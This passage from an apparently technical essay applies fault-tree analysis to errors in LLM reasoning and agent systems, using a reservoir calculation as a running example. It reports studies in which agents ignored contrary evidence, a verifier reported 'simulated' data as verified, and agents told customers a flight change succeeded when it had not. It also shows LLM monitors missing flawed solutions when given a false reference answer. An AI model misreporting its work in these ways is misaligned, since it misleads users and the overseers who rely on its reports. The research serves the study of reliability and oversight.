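Repair can take more work than it seems when errors spread through a functional-dependency gate. In the reservoir tree, the survey report acts as the trigger for the three storage routes. Ruijters and Stoelinga explain that, without repairs, an analyst can replace such a gate with an OR gate for each component, whose inputs are the trigger and the component's own failure. The reservoir tree already treats the survey error this way. With repairs, the replacement is valid only if fixing the trigger also fixes the components. Correcting the survey does not fix the three storage estimates based on the old data, so each route has to start again.

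*Repairable fault trees* specify what event starts a repair, which components it covers and in what order the repairs happen. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that the usual formulas are not enough for these trees, because the analyst has to follow the system through time. Basgöze and colleagues leave repairs out of their program, but their way of handling order would also work for a simple check. They analyse each dynamic part of a tree separately, replace it with one basic event that has the resulting probability, and solve the rest as a static tree. In the same way, the rough demand figure and its checker can become a single event with probability 0.034.

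### Evidence that agents did not use

The remaining question is how large c is in practice. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of six systems in which several language-model agents work together, mostly on research questions. Claude, a language model, read each run in full and recorded where the error behind the failure began and what happened to it afterwards.

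| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| The run failed | 95 |
| Evidence against the error appeared before the failure | 68 |
| An agent acted on that evidence | 7 |
| An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation | 29 |
| Some response followed, such as a retry or a new plan | 34 |
| The response removed part of the error | 4 |
| The response removed the whole error | 0 |

Contrary evidence was present in 72% of the runs, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Usually the agents never mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs one acknowledged it and carried on. In one of these runs, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

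The agents had time to react, because the typical error entered 18% of the way through a run and the failure came another two-thirds of the run later. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of runs, but even then the agent tended to change its next action and keep the belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form. Similarly, a model might respond to a question about the number of days by redoing the division with the same wrong demand figure.

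Going back to an earlier point would not always help either. According to the annotations, restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored run would have repeated the error.

These figures don't estimate coverage. Wang and colleagues sampled only failed runs and traced only errors whose consequences reached the failure, which excludes any error that agents had completely repaired. Agents did repair some errors in these runs. In 88 of the runs, people had earlier marked the step they held responsible for the failure. Claude placed the origin later than the marked step in 11 of those runs, mostly because the agents had repaired the marked mistake and a different one had caused the failure. No person has checked a sample of the annotations, although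 Claude's origin was within one step of the human mark in 59% of the 88 runs.

Checking the agents' reasoning could not have caught some failures. Wang and colleagues searched all 58 runs of the Magentic-One system in a public collection. In 26 runs, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and in 25 of those, the program running the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A fault tree of such a system needs a basic event for failures of that program.

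### Recovery from errors that researchers inject

Estimating coverage requires counting all errors, including those that did no harm. Researchers can get this count by introducing the errors themselves.

Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, imitated memory faults by changing two bits in one randomly chosen weight, one of the billions of numbers that make up a model, and leaving it damaged until the run ended. They measured recovery on AgentDojo, a set of multi-turn tool-use tasks. Among runs with a malformed tool call, the agent still completed the task correctly in 24.4% with Qwen3.6-27B, 25.9% with Qwen3.8-27B and 3.3% with Granite4.1-30B. Some agents noticed that the intended change had not happened and issued a corrected call. Others compared the call with the tool's specification and found the mismatch.

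The damage sometimes made a model repeat one token until it reached its output limit, and no run recovered from that. AgentDojo stops a run when a turn contains no valid action, so these runs had no later step that could repair the error.

These rates probably understate how often agents repaired a call, because a run counts as a failure if the agent repaired the call but then made an unrelated mistake. But a malformed call is easy to notice. Rubey and colleagues also saw fluent, valid actions with wrong content, such as a misread number, but give no recovery rate for those.

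In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested errors of this quieter kind. A program intercepted an agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one. For example, it changed London to Manchester in a weather request, so the agent received the weather for Manchester. Gurram compared each altered run with a normal run of the same task by the same model, using a program that checked the tool calls and the values in the answer.

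Over 1,085 pairs from seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Of the 516 answers that were right in the normal run, 55.4% became wrong. This understates the effect, because some models often made no working tool call, so the corrupted argument could do no damage. Where the altered run made at least one call and every call was valid, 67.1% of the right answers became wrong, so repair saved at most a third. In more than half of all the cases that turned from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. Current agents may do better, because the models tested were fairly old, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and o3-mini, and the prompt did not describe the tools' parameters.

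The experiment also shows how much a checker depends on the information it is given. Three language models judged the same answers using a description of the task but not the correct values. Their majority verdicts put the increase in the error rate from the injected errors at only 2.5 percentage points, while the true increase was 22 points.

Gurram also tested a rule-based monitor that withheld an answer after repeated tool errors, or when the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. On 475 tasks, GPT-4o-mini without the monitor gave 144 right answers and 331 wrong ones. In separate runs with the monitor, the monitor withheld answers on 30% of the tasks that the model had previously got wrong and 60% of those it had got right. Some of this difference could be chance variation between runs, but the monitor clearly failed to separate wrong answers from right ones. Withholding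 an answer does less damage than replacing it with a wrong one, but f matters in both cases.

### Evidence that comes too late

A check has to come before the agent uses a wrong subanswer. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated airline bookings, blocking a requested flight change but having the tool report success. The agent could discover the problem by rereading the reservation.

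Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs, typically by telling the customer that the flight had changed. In 17 of those 101 runs, the unchanged reservation had been visible before the agent first used the report. In 57 it never appeared, and in 27 it appeared only afterwards. By the end of the run, 26 of those 27 agents no longer stood by the false report, but this did not undo what they had already done. The equivalent in a reasoning tree would be correcting the demand figure after another calculation has used it.

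Recovery depended largely on whether the model routinely re-read the reservation before using the report. GPT-5.6-luna did so in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report only once. DeepSeek-V4-pro never re-read the reservation in 30 runs and relied on the report every time. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to re-read the reservation, reliance on the report rose from 76 of the 115 runs they compared to all 115.

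These results agree with an older survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), which concluded that self-correction works well when reliable outside feedback is available. The survey found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks using feedback from prompting alone.

### Whose mistake it appears to be

Models correct an error more readily when it seems to come from someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented identical errors as either the user's or the model's own. It reports that 14 models without special training for reasoning had a "blind spot" of 64.5%, meaning they failed to correct errors in their own text that they corrected in a user's. The errors were injected, so this figure doesn't measure how often models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use.

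In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by putting a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asking the model to audit its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim verbatim as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these versions significantly raised the share of runs in which the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. For Llama-3.3-70B on arithmetic, repeating the claim as a memory entry raised that share from 0% to 87%.

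Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely helped, so pointing to the right line does not fully explain the effect. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors didn't work either. Chen and colleagues conclude that models can often check the claim but have not learned to reject a line of their own reasoning.

Each combination had only 30 tasks, and Chen and colleagues chose tasks on which the model had previously failed to correct the claim. The share of right final answers hardly changed, which matters more for coverage. The models often reached the right answer without mentioning the false claim. Explicit rejection is still valuable in a decomposition tree because it can keep other branches from relying on the same wrong subanswer.

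A decomposition tree can pass each subanswer to a new model call for checking, which makes it easy to present the subanswer as someone else's claim. The accompanying instructions affect whether the model accepts that claim. Chen and colleagues planted false claims in tasks that Qwen2.5-72B had previously solved. The model adopted a claim from the memory entry 3.3% of the time, but this rose to 70% when they added a sentence telling it to treat the memory as true and not verify it.

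## Wrong steps that leave the answer right

A run can contain a wrong step that nobody repairs and still end with the right answer. The simplest model of a chain of reasoning rules this out, because it counts the chain as right exactly when every step is right. Its fault tree is one OR gate, with every step a single-point failure.

### The weakest-link model

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) use this model to train a *process reward model*, a language model that estimates whether each step of a solution is right. Labelling steps by hand takes much more work than checking a final answer. Under the weakest-link assumption, an answer is right if and only if every step is right, so given enough solutions, the reward model can learn which steps are likely to be wrong without any step labels. On a test of finding the first error in mathematical solutions, it averaged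 40.2 out of 100, against 38.1 for the next-best method that also learned from final answers alone.

The assumption is meant for reasoning that never backtracks, where every step after an error inherits it. Jia and colleagues explain that it fails when a model backtracks, because a later step may correct an earlier mistake, so a solution can contain an error and still end with the right answer. They propose drawing the reasoning as a graph that links each conclusion to its premises, deleting whatever the model has retracted, and judging only what remains. They have not tested this idea.

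Even then, the graph would not match a fault tree for wrong answers. By their definition, the graph contains an error if any statement in it is false. The wrong date for the dam would count, though it is harmless, because the model never retracted it. They also acknowledge that models sometimes reach a right answer through flawed reasoning, and deleting retracted steps doesn't change that.

### Twenty-four right answers with a false step

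Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured how often solutions to hard physics problems contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer. They took 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions at the limit of what models can answer, and had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write one solution per question in numbered steps. They labelled each of the 237 solutions for whether the final answer was right and for the first false step, if any.

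In 130 solutions, the answer was right and the reasoning had no errors. In 83, the answer was wrong, and in the remaining 24, the answer was right but at least one step was false. So the weakest-link model fails for 24 of the 107 solutions that contain an error, or 22%.

Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 errors by their relationship to the conclusion. The last column below translates their groups into fault-tree terms.

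| Group | Errors | Example | Fault-tree category |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an abandoned branch, or repaired | 8 | A solution gave a matrix rank one, then worked out its true rank a few steps later | Inconsequential if abandoned, recoverable if repaired |
| Side claim | 7 | A solution misdescribed a wave's phase when the question asked only for its amplitude | Inconsequential |
| Numerical or algebraic slip that the conclusion survived | 7 | The same wrong factor appeared twice in a product and cancelled | Too small to count as a failure, or outside a coherent tree |
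| Real failure of the argument | 2 | A solution gave the right direction of change for the wrong quantity | None |

None of the 24 is a masked error, because a solution written once has no second answer to outvote a mistake.

The seven slips are the hardest group to classify. Some slips are too small to change the answer, such as a demand figure that is 2% too high in the reservoir example. A slip that cancels out, however, would have changed the answer if it had occurred only once.

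In the two real failures, the models reached the right answer by luck. One question asked in part whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a certain quantity up or down. The quantity was a resonance frequency, but the model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. The mute's added mass also lowers the frequency, so the answer was right. The other question asked how many values in a physical spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly concluded that two of the values were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still right. This second case could arguably be classed with the slips. Fault trees have no category for luck, and under the No Miracles Rule, analysts should not count on it.

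The weakest-link assumption may still be good enough for training a process reward model. Jia and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the error-free solutions in one training set with solutions that contained errors but were labelled as right, and the score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. In the physics solutions, 16% of the right answers came with a false step, which is within the range they tested. But even if a model can learn well from mostly correct labels, an overseer reading one solution needs to know whether that solution contains an error.

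### Agreeing that there is an error but not where

The labels for the exact step are much less certain than those for the answer. In a pilot, six annotators independently marked 18 solutions. In the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models labelled all 237 through a structured debate.

| Question | Agreement between pairs of pilot annotators | Agreement between physicists and models |
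|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer right? | 93% | 96% |
| Does the solution contain an error? | 86% | 79% |
| Which step is the first false one? | 43% | 51% |

Choosing steps at random would have produced 15% agreement in the last cell. The annotators disagreed partly because an error may become explicit only gradually, so two neighbouring steps can both be defensible choices. Counting neighbouring steps as a match raised agreement in the pilot to 64%. The annotators also disagreed about how to treat exploration. Under the final rule, trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but making a false claim while trying it is.

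The breakdown of the 24 errors is rough because an author had to settle the label for 16 of them, and the group of eight depends on the rule about exploration. This suggests that two analysts of a fault tree will probably agree on whether the top event occurred but may well disagree about which basic event caused it.

Yeadon and colleagues also gave the solutions to eight language models acting as monitors. Without the reference answer, the monitors flagged about half of the 24 solutions on average. Giving them the reference answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points, but the share of the 24 they flagged fell by 8 points, which could be chance. A rule that only compares final answers would have missed all 24, but it would have scored higher overall than any monitor did without the reference answer.

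The monitors relied on the reference answer even when it was false. Yeadon and colleagues took solutions with wrong answers and told the monitors that each wrong answer was correct. The monitors flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. Someone who believes the number of days is right will probably read the steps behind it less critically, which matters if another branch will reuse one of them.

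### Unsupported steps on the way to an answer

An error matters mainly when the final answer depends on it. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced this dependence for Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on logic-grid puzzles, the 24 Game (combining given numbers to make 24) and planning problems. A language model first classifies each step, for example as deriving a result, opening a hypothesis or checking something. An ordinary program then builds a tree of the results reached so far. Because these tasks have strict rules, the program can determine whether a new result follows from earlier ones and whether a branch can still lead to a solution. The program also shows the path of results that the final answer depends on.

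The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, and then of right answers, that had each kind of unsupported step on their path.

| Unsupported step | Logic puzzles | 24 Game | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deriving a result that earlier results do not permit | 35 / 15 | 65 / 1 | 79 / 13 |
| Committing to an answer that earlier results or the task contradict | 24 / 4 | 60 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
| Recording a false outcome for a check | 23 / 3 | – | 21 / 10 |
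| Rejecting a branch that could still succeed | 10 / 4 | 0 / 1 | 2 / 2 |

Impermissible derivations are the most common of these errors in reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. Li and colleagues write that such derivations account for most wrong answers on every task, but the figure for the logic puzzles is only 35%. The model's own checks caught fewer than a third of these derivations.

Most impermissible derivations, however, never reached the path to the answer. Only 6% did in the logic puzzles, 14% in the 24 Game and 9% in planning. Even in runs that ended correctly, about 62% of the tokens were in steps that the answer did not use. An overseer who picked an error at random from one of these runs would usually pick an inconsequential one.

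Some right answers rested on an impermissible derivation, which could not happen under the weakest-link model. One likely reason is that the program tests whether a result follows, not whether it is true, so it counts a guess about who lives in the fifth house as impermissible even when the guess is correct. Right answers almost never rested on such derivations in the 24 Game, presumably because the answer is the calculation itself and includes any step that breaks the rules.

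Wrongly rejecting a good branch did not make a wrong answer more likely, but in the median case the model used 37.5% of the run's tokens after the rejection without going back to the branch. The model could still reach the answer by other routes. In a fault tree, the rejection would be one input to an AND gate, so it would lead to a wrong answer only if the other routes failed too.

These results come from one small model on tasks that a program can check completely. Li and colleagues exclude mathematical proof, where it is much harder to define which branches can still succeed.

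### A proof and a number have different top events

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, had experts with PhD-level training review 888 proofs written by language models. The experts sorted errors into two kinds:

- A *fatal* error invalidates the overall argument or prevents it from establishing the conclusion. Proving only one direction of an equivalence is an example.
- A *recoverable* error is a local fault that a small correction or some extra justification would fix, without changing the proof's strategy. Notation slips and minor algebraic mistakes are examples.

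An error is "recoverable" here if somebody could fix it, even if nobody does. Unlike a recoverable error in a fault tree, such an error may do no harm if left uncorrected, so a notation slip is often closer to an inconsequential error.

One of the proofs is meant to show that, among all smooth closed curves around a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, an error the expert marked as recoverable. The error in step 9 is fatal because the proof has shown only that any curve with the shortest perimeter must be a circle, and step 9 concludes that the circle has the shortest perimeter without showing that a shortest curve exists.

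The conclusion is still true. If the question had been "Which curve has the shortest perimeter?", "a circle" would have been the right answer despite the error in step 9. The top event in the question's fault tree is a wrong answer, while the top event in the proof's is an argument that fails to establish its conclusion. A step can therefore be a single-point failure for the proof and harmless for the question.

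An error can also make a numerical answer wrong but do little harm to a proof. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, a solution counts the ways to seat 14 delegates and multiplies 6 by 518,400 to get 3,104,400 instead of 3,110,400, so its answer is wrong. The same slip would be minor in a proof that there are more than three million ways to seat them, because the correct product is also above three million.

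A step that produces the right value for a bad reason is good enough for a calculation but not for a proof. Suppose a model is calculating how many days a town's reservoir will last and takes the water demand from the wrong year's table. If demand happened to be the same in both years, the number of days is right, but the calculation gives no evidence that the reservoir will last. The same mistake might produce a wrong number next year.

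The choice of top event changes the failure rate of the 237 physics solutions considerably:

| Top event | Solutions that fail |
|---|---|
| The final answer is wrong | 83 (35%) |
| The final answer is wrong, or the argument behind a right answer really fails | 85 (36%) |
| The solution contains any false step | 107 (45%) |

The middle figure could be a little too low, because Yeadon and colleagues labelled only the first false step, and a harmless one may have come before a serious one. The first figure depends on the reference answers, which also need checking, because 16 of the 99 questions the team reviewed closely had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically flawed.

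AdvancedMathBench uses more than one top event. Under its definitions, a recoverable error does not necessarily invalidate a proof. But its scoring follows the weakest-link model, treating a proof as correct only if the experts found no errors of either kind, so a model that finds nothing wrong with a proof containing one notation slip gets no credit.

Language models that verify proofs also apply different standards. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 95 valid proofs and was too strict in 94 of those cases, for example by treating a conventional omission as a serious gap. It also accepted 112 invalid proofs. The much smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones.

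Kong and colleagues asked their experts to read beyond the first error because it is often trivial. Yeadon and colleagues deliberately recorded the first false step, because judging which step is most responsible for the answer is less reliable. In an example from their instructions to annotators, a solution misreads a height at step 2 and then makes a separate mistake at step 7 that determines the answer, but the label still goes to step 2.

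*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a wrong run can reach the right answer only if the first error is corrected. This holds in the weakest-link model, but not if the first error is in an abandoned branch. Correcting the first error is often not enough either. On problems that a model had failed 128 times, replacing the first wrong step with a better one raised the success rate from 0.07% to 1.56%.

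### Errors that cancel

The wrong factor that appeared twice in a product needs a different kind of fault tree, as a simpler case shows. Suppose the water in the reservoir is 3 metres below the full mark, which is at a height of 50 metres. Step A writes the difference as −3, and step B adds it to 50, giving a water level of 47 metres. If A drops the minus sign or B subtracts instead of adding, the result is 53. But if both happen, the calculation is 50 − 3, and the level is right.

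The level is wrong when exactly one of the two steps is wrong. If each is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the other, the probability of a wrong level is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

An OR gate would give 0.19, because it includes the 1% of runs in which both steps are wrong.

This system is not coherent, since a second error can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Its fault tree needs a NOT gate, and *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) explains that such a gate allows working components to contribute to a failure. Minimal cut sets list only failures, so they don't describe this system. An error in A makes the level wrong when B is right, but errors in both leave it right. A run with an error in A may therefore still have a right answer.

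Analysts list *prime implicants* instead. A prime implicant is a set of conditions, each stating that a component is wrong or that it is right, which guarantees the top event and no longer does so if any condition is removed. The water level has two:

- A wrong and B right
- A right and B wrong

Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, notes that the standard upper bounds on probability don't always hold. Each of the two prime implicants has probability 0.09, so the formula for the minimal cut set upper bound gives 1 − 0.91² = 0.172, which is below the true value of 0.18. The sum, 0.09 + 0.09, is exact because the two prime implicants can never both hold.

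Importance measures also become harder to interpret. The level is wrong with probability 0.9 if A is wrong and 0.1 if A is right, so A's Birnbaum importance is 0.8. In general it is 1 − 2q, where q is the probability that B is wrong. If B were wrong 60% of the time, A's importance would be −0.2, and making A perfectly reliable would raise the chance of a wrong level from 0.58 to 0.60. A negative value requires a step that is wrong more often than right, which could happen if a model consistently misapplies a sign convention.

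Even the value of 0.8 is misleading, because changing A changes the level's result in every run, whatever B does. An error in A makes the result wrong in the 90% of runs where B is right, and makes it right in the 10% where B is wrong. The Birnbaum formula subtracts the second figure from the first, but the probability that the result depends on A is their sum, which is 1.

Andrews and Beeson wrote in *Birnbaum's Measure of Component Importance for Noncoherent Systems* (2003) that importance analysis of noncoherent systems was generally inaccurate because the existing measures were all meant for coherent ones. They proposed an extension of Birnbaum's measure. In *Importance Measures for Non-Coherent-System Analysis* (2003), they used it to extend four other common measures, because repairing a component can contribute to a system failure just as a fault can.

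In reasoning, correcting one of two errors that cancel out can make a right answer wrong, though it would seem odd for a hardware repair to cause a failure. If both steps are wrong and an overseer corrects only A, the level changes from 47, which is right, to 53, which is wrong. Checking A is still worthwhile on average because it lowers the chance of a wrong level from 0.18 to 0.10, but in one run in a hundred it makes a right answer wrong.

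Shared causes make a wrong answer less likely here, the opposite of their effect in a vote. If one misunderstanding causes both sign errors, they cancel. With a beta factor of 0.5, the chance of a wrong level falls from 0.18 to about 0.095, and if all the errors were shared it would be zero. The physics solution with the repeated factor was an extreme case, since it contained a single mistake that was used twice.

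Cancelling matters more in long chains. If a yes-or-no question takes ten steps and every error reverses the verdict, the final answer is wrong only when the number of errors is odd. With an error rate of 0.1 per step, the probability of a wrong answer is (1 − 0.8¹⁰) / 2 = 0.45, whereas an OR gate would give 0.65. The probability never rises above one half, however long the chain gets.

The ten-step chain has 512 prime implicants, each of which specifies the state of all ten steps. A binary decision diagram needs only 19 questions, because it just tracks whether the number of errors so far is odd or even. Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews recommend such diagrams for non-coherent trees in *An Efficient Real-time Method of Analysis for Non-coherent Fault Trees*. In *Prime Implicants for Modularised Non-coherent Fault Trees Using Binary Decision Diagrams*, they reduce a tree to smaller subtrees,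 then build a diagram for each.

Errors can also interact without cancelling arithmetically. Suppose the demand figure is moderately wrong, an error nobody would notice on its own. If the storage estimate is also wildly wrong, the reservoir appears to hold enough water for 900 years, so someone redoes the calculation and corrects both figures. "Demand wrong and storage right" is then a prime implicant, because the demand error goes uncorrected when the storage estimate is right.

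An analyst can often keep the rest of the tree coherent by treating the interacting steps as one component. Steps A and B become a single basic event, "the water level is wrong", with probability 0.18. A reviewer then has to check both steps, because correcting only one may make a correct level wrong.

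## What changes when the tree is built while the reasoning runs

An engineer can draw a pump's fault tree before the pump runs. The reservoir's tree was also complete in advance, because the example fixed the three routes, the vote and the final division. Many language-model systems generate their questions as they run, so nobody has a list of components at the start.

### Systems that write their own subquestions

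*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system of this kind for inputs too long for a model to read at once. A program stores the input as a variable, and the main model sees only a few facts about it, such as its length and first few words. The main model then writes code that can look at part of the input, cut it into pieces, call a language model on each piece and store the results in new variables. It reads a short extract of whatever the code printed, then writes the next piece of code. The run ends when the code sets a variable named "Final".

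A depth limit controls the splitting. At depth 0, the main model can't call other models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary language models, and at greater depths the models it calls can split their own tasks again. On a set of 20 questions that each require comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a long list, GPT-5 scored 43.9 at depth 0 and 58.0, 65.5 and 76.0 at depths 1, 2 and 3. Qwen3-Coder did not benefit in the same way, scoring 43.5, 48.0, 26.0 and 32.0 on a related task. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to syntax errors that Qwen3-Coder often made in its code and that models further down repeated. Each extra level adds components that all have to work, so deeper splitting helps only if asking smaller questions prevents more errors than the extra steps introduce.

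*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) gives a more formal version. When the model writes a question between two special markers, it pauses and a new copy of the model starts with that question. The program adds the copy's answer to the paused text, and the first model continues from there, so its next question depends on that answer. The copy starts without the original question, so it is unlikely to detect that it was given the wrong question to answer.

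### An early answer that changes the later questions

Suppose a model has to work out how long the reservoir will last, with no instruction to use three routes. It finds the capacity table and has to decide whether the table is reliable enough to use alone. The right answer is no, because route 2, which reads the table, is wrong one time in ten. If the model answers no, it calculates the volume by all three routes and takes a vote. If it answers yes, it uses only route 2.

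A mistaken yes removes the vote and two of the routes, even though it doesn't put a wrong number into the calculation. The minimal cut sets are then {S}, {D} and {X2}, and the chance of a wrong number of days rises from 0.062 to 0.127.

A fault tree can represent this if the analyst knows about the decision beforehand. The early answer becomes a yes-or-no event with a separate subtree for each value. If the model answers wrongly 10% of the time, the number of days is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.062 + 0.1 × 0.127 = 0.068. But the number of subtrees grows quickly. If each of ten answers could lead to one of two next questions, there would be 1,024 possible runs, and a language model can choose from far more than two questions each time.

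The opposite mistake can help. A model that wrongly treats a sound table as unreliable may also calculate the volume in other ways and find an error it would otherwise have missed. Trees that grow during the run are therefore not always coherent.

### Missing questions and bad splits

Some of the water in a reservoir may lie below the outlet pipe, where the town can't use it. If this is a fifth of the water and the model never generates a question about it, the calculated number of days is a quarter too high, even if the survey, the demand figure, the vote and all three routes are right.

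The structure function indicates no failure. An overseer could confirm every component in the tree and still approve the wrong number. In the classroom exercise, an inspection of the tank would have revealed the relay that students left out of their fault tree, but a question that the model never generated leaves no step in the log to inspect.

A model can also split the task badly, so that it correctly answers the wrong question. If it looks up the town's average demand over a whole year, the figure may be accurate, but the town might use a third more water in a dry summer.

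The analyst can give each split its own basic event, "the subquestions do not add up to the parent question", and make it an input to the parent's OR gate. Every such event is a single-point failure. The reservoir tree has two splits, one of the root question and one of the storage estimate. The second would be bad if, for example, all three routes calculated the reservoir's full capacity although it is now half empty. The vote couldn't correct this error, because all three routes would answer the same wrong question. If each split were bad with probability 0.02, the chance of a wrong number of days would rise from 0.062 to 0.099.

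Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that splits matter this much. They tested GPT-5.2 on problems made up of interdependent subproblems. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved alone, as a recursive language model, and as a recursive language model with hints on how to split them.

| | Overall | Mathematics | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
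| Recursive | 50.6 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did much worse when it chose its own splits than when it solved the problem whole. With the hints, the same model did better than it had on the whole problem, and it reliably wrote out a graph of the subproblems and solved them one by one. An analyst could also use such a graph to draw a fault tree before the model answers the subproblems.

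A bad first split is not always fatal. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that recursive models frequently recovered from one, though the first attempt still affected the overall score. Recovery is less likely when other agents just carry out the task they receive. Wang and colleagues traced failed runs back to their origins and found that 20% of those from one system, CaptainAgent, went wrong at the start because the manager gave the group the wrong task.

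### Programs that draw fault trees

HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies), a method from 1999, generates fault trees from a model of the system, so engineers don't have to draw them by hand. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) describes the method's three phases. An engineer first models the components, their connections and how each component can fail. The program then builds the fault trees by working backwards from the system's outputs to its inputs, and finally it analyses them.

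For the reservoir, the engineer's notes would look like this:

- The final division gives a wrong result if either of its inputs is wrong.
- The vote gives a wrong result if V occurs or at least two of its inputs are wrong.
- Each route gives a wrong result if it makes its own mistake or the survey is wrong.

The program would start from the number of days and work back to the division, then the demand figure and the vote, then the routes and finally the survey. This would produce the same fault tree as before. It would also avoid the mistake people sometimes make of giving the survey error more than one name, because the model contains a single survey connected to three routes.

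Tunctürk and colleagues used this approach for their system that reads chemical-hazard pages, but they wrote the failure logic by hand. They name automation as a next step. The tool HiP-HOPS-LLM can generate the logic from a workflow in LangGraph, a library for connecting agents. They expect the generated logic to include the fallback rule for missing answers, which their own network left out and which caused the vote's only failure.

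This works because the developer writes a LangGraph workflow before the run, including the possible destinations of each branch. A recursive language model has no workflow written in advance. It writes code as it goes, and before each piece of code runs, a program could trace which variables feed which calls and extend the fault tree. The tree would then show how subanswers pass through variables, but not how the printed text that the main model reads affects what it writes next.

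Other programs can analyse a system whose behaviour changes after a failure. *Automatic Generation of Minimal Cut Sets* (Kromodimoeljo and Lindsay, 2015) uses a model checker, a program that searches all the ways a system can behave. It looks for a sequence of events that breaks a safety requirement, records which components failed, and checks whether a smaller set of failures would be enough. It then excludes that minimal cut set and searches again until it finds no more. Kromodimoeljo and Lindsay tested the method on the hydraulic system of the Airbus A320, with 11 components that can fail. The same kind of search could deal with a model that wrongly relies on the capacity table, since the mistake leads to a different sequence of events.

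Kromodimoeljo and Lindsay's method could not deal with the forgotten outlet pipe, because they assume the analyst has already identified every component failure of interest and put it into the model.

Fault trees can also be learned from observations of a system, according to *Fault Trees from Data* (2019). This would require many runs with the same components. A model that words its questions differently each time doesn't provide such runs unless the analyst sorts the questions into types, such as looking up a figure or adding up a list.

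### Treating the tree as random

Even if nobody can predict a particular tree, an analyst may know what such trees are usually like. Suppose a question splits into two subquestions with probability 0.4, and its answer is right only if both subanswers are. Otherwise, the model answers it directly and is wrong with probability 0.02. If subquestions behave in the same way as the root question, each has the same probability q of a wrong answer. The OR formula then gives

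q = 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × (1 − (1 − q)²) = 0.012 + 0.4(2q − q²).

This is the quadratic equation 0.4q² + 0.2q − 0.012 = 0, and its positive solution is about 0.054. That value follows roughly from the size of the average tree. Each question has 0.8 children on average, so the average tree has 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 questions, and the model answers three of them directly. Three answers that are each wrong 2% of the time add up to about 0.06, slightly more than the exact figure.

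The result depends heavily on how often questions split. If the probability of a split were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the root answer would be wrong 14% of the time. Every tree would still stop growing eventually, but a few would be so large that the average size would be infinite.

Suppose the system now asks every subquestion three times and takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong with probability m = 3q² − 2q³, which replaces q in the brackets:

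q = 0.012 + 0.4(2m − m²)

The solution is about 0.012. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from runs where the model answers the root question directly, because the system sends that question to the model only once.

But each question now has 0.4 × 2 × 3 = 2.4 children on average, so each level of the tree is on average 2.4 times as large as the one above. The tenth level would contain more than 6,000 questions on average. In 38% of runs, the tree would never stop growing and the system would never give an answer.

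A depth cap prevents this, but the model must then answer some questions it would otherwise have split. The next table uses an assumed error rate of 30% for these forced answers.

| Levels of splitting allowed | Root error, each asked once | Average number of questions | Root error, with votes | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.132 | 1 | 0.132 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 1.8 | 0.049 | 3.4 |
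| 2 | 0.096 | 2.4 | 0.018 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 0.085 | 3.0 | 0.013 | 23 |
| 4 | 0.077 | 3.4 | 0.012 | 56 |
| No cap | 0.054 | 5 | – | Infinite |

Three levels of splitting provide almost all of the benefit of voting. Adding a fourth level more than doubles the number of questions but lowers the error by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

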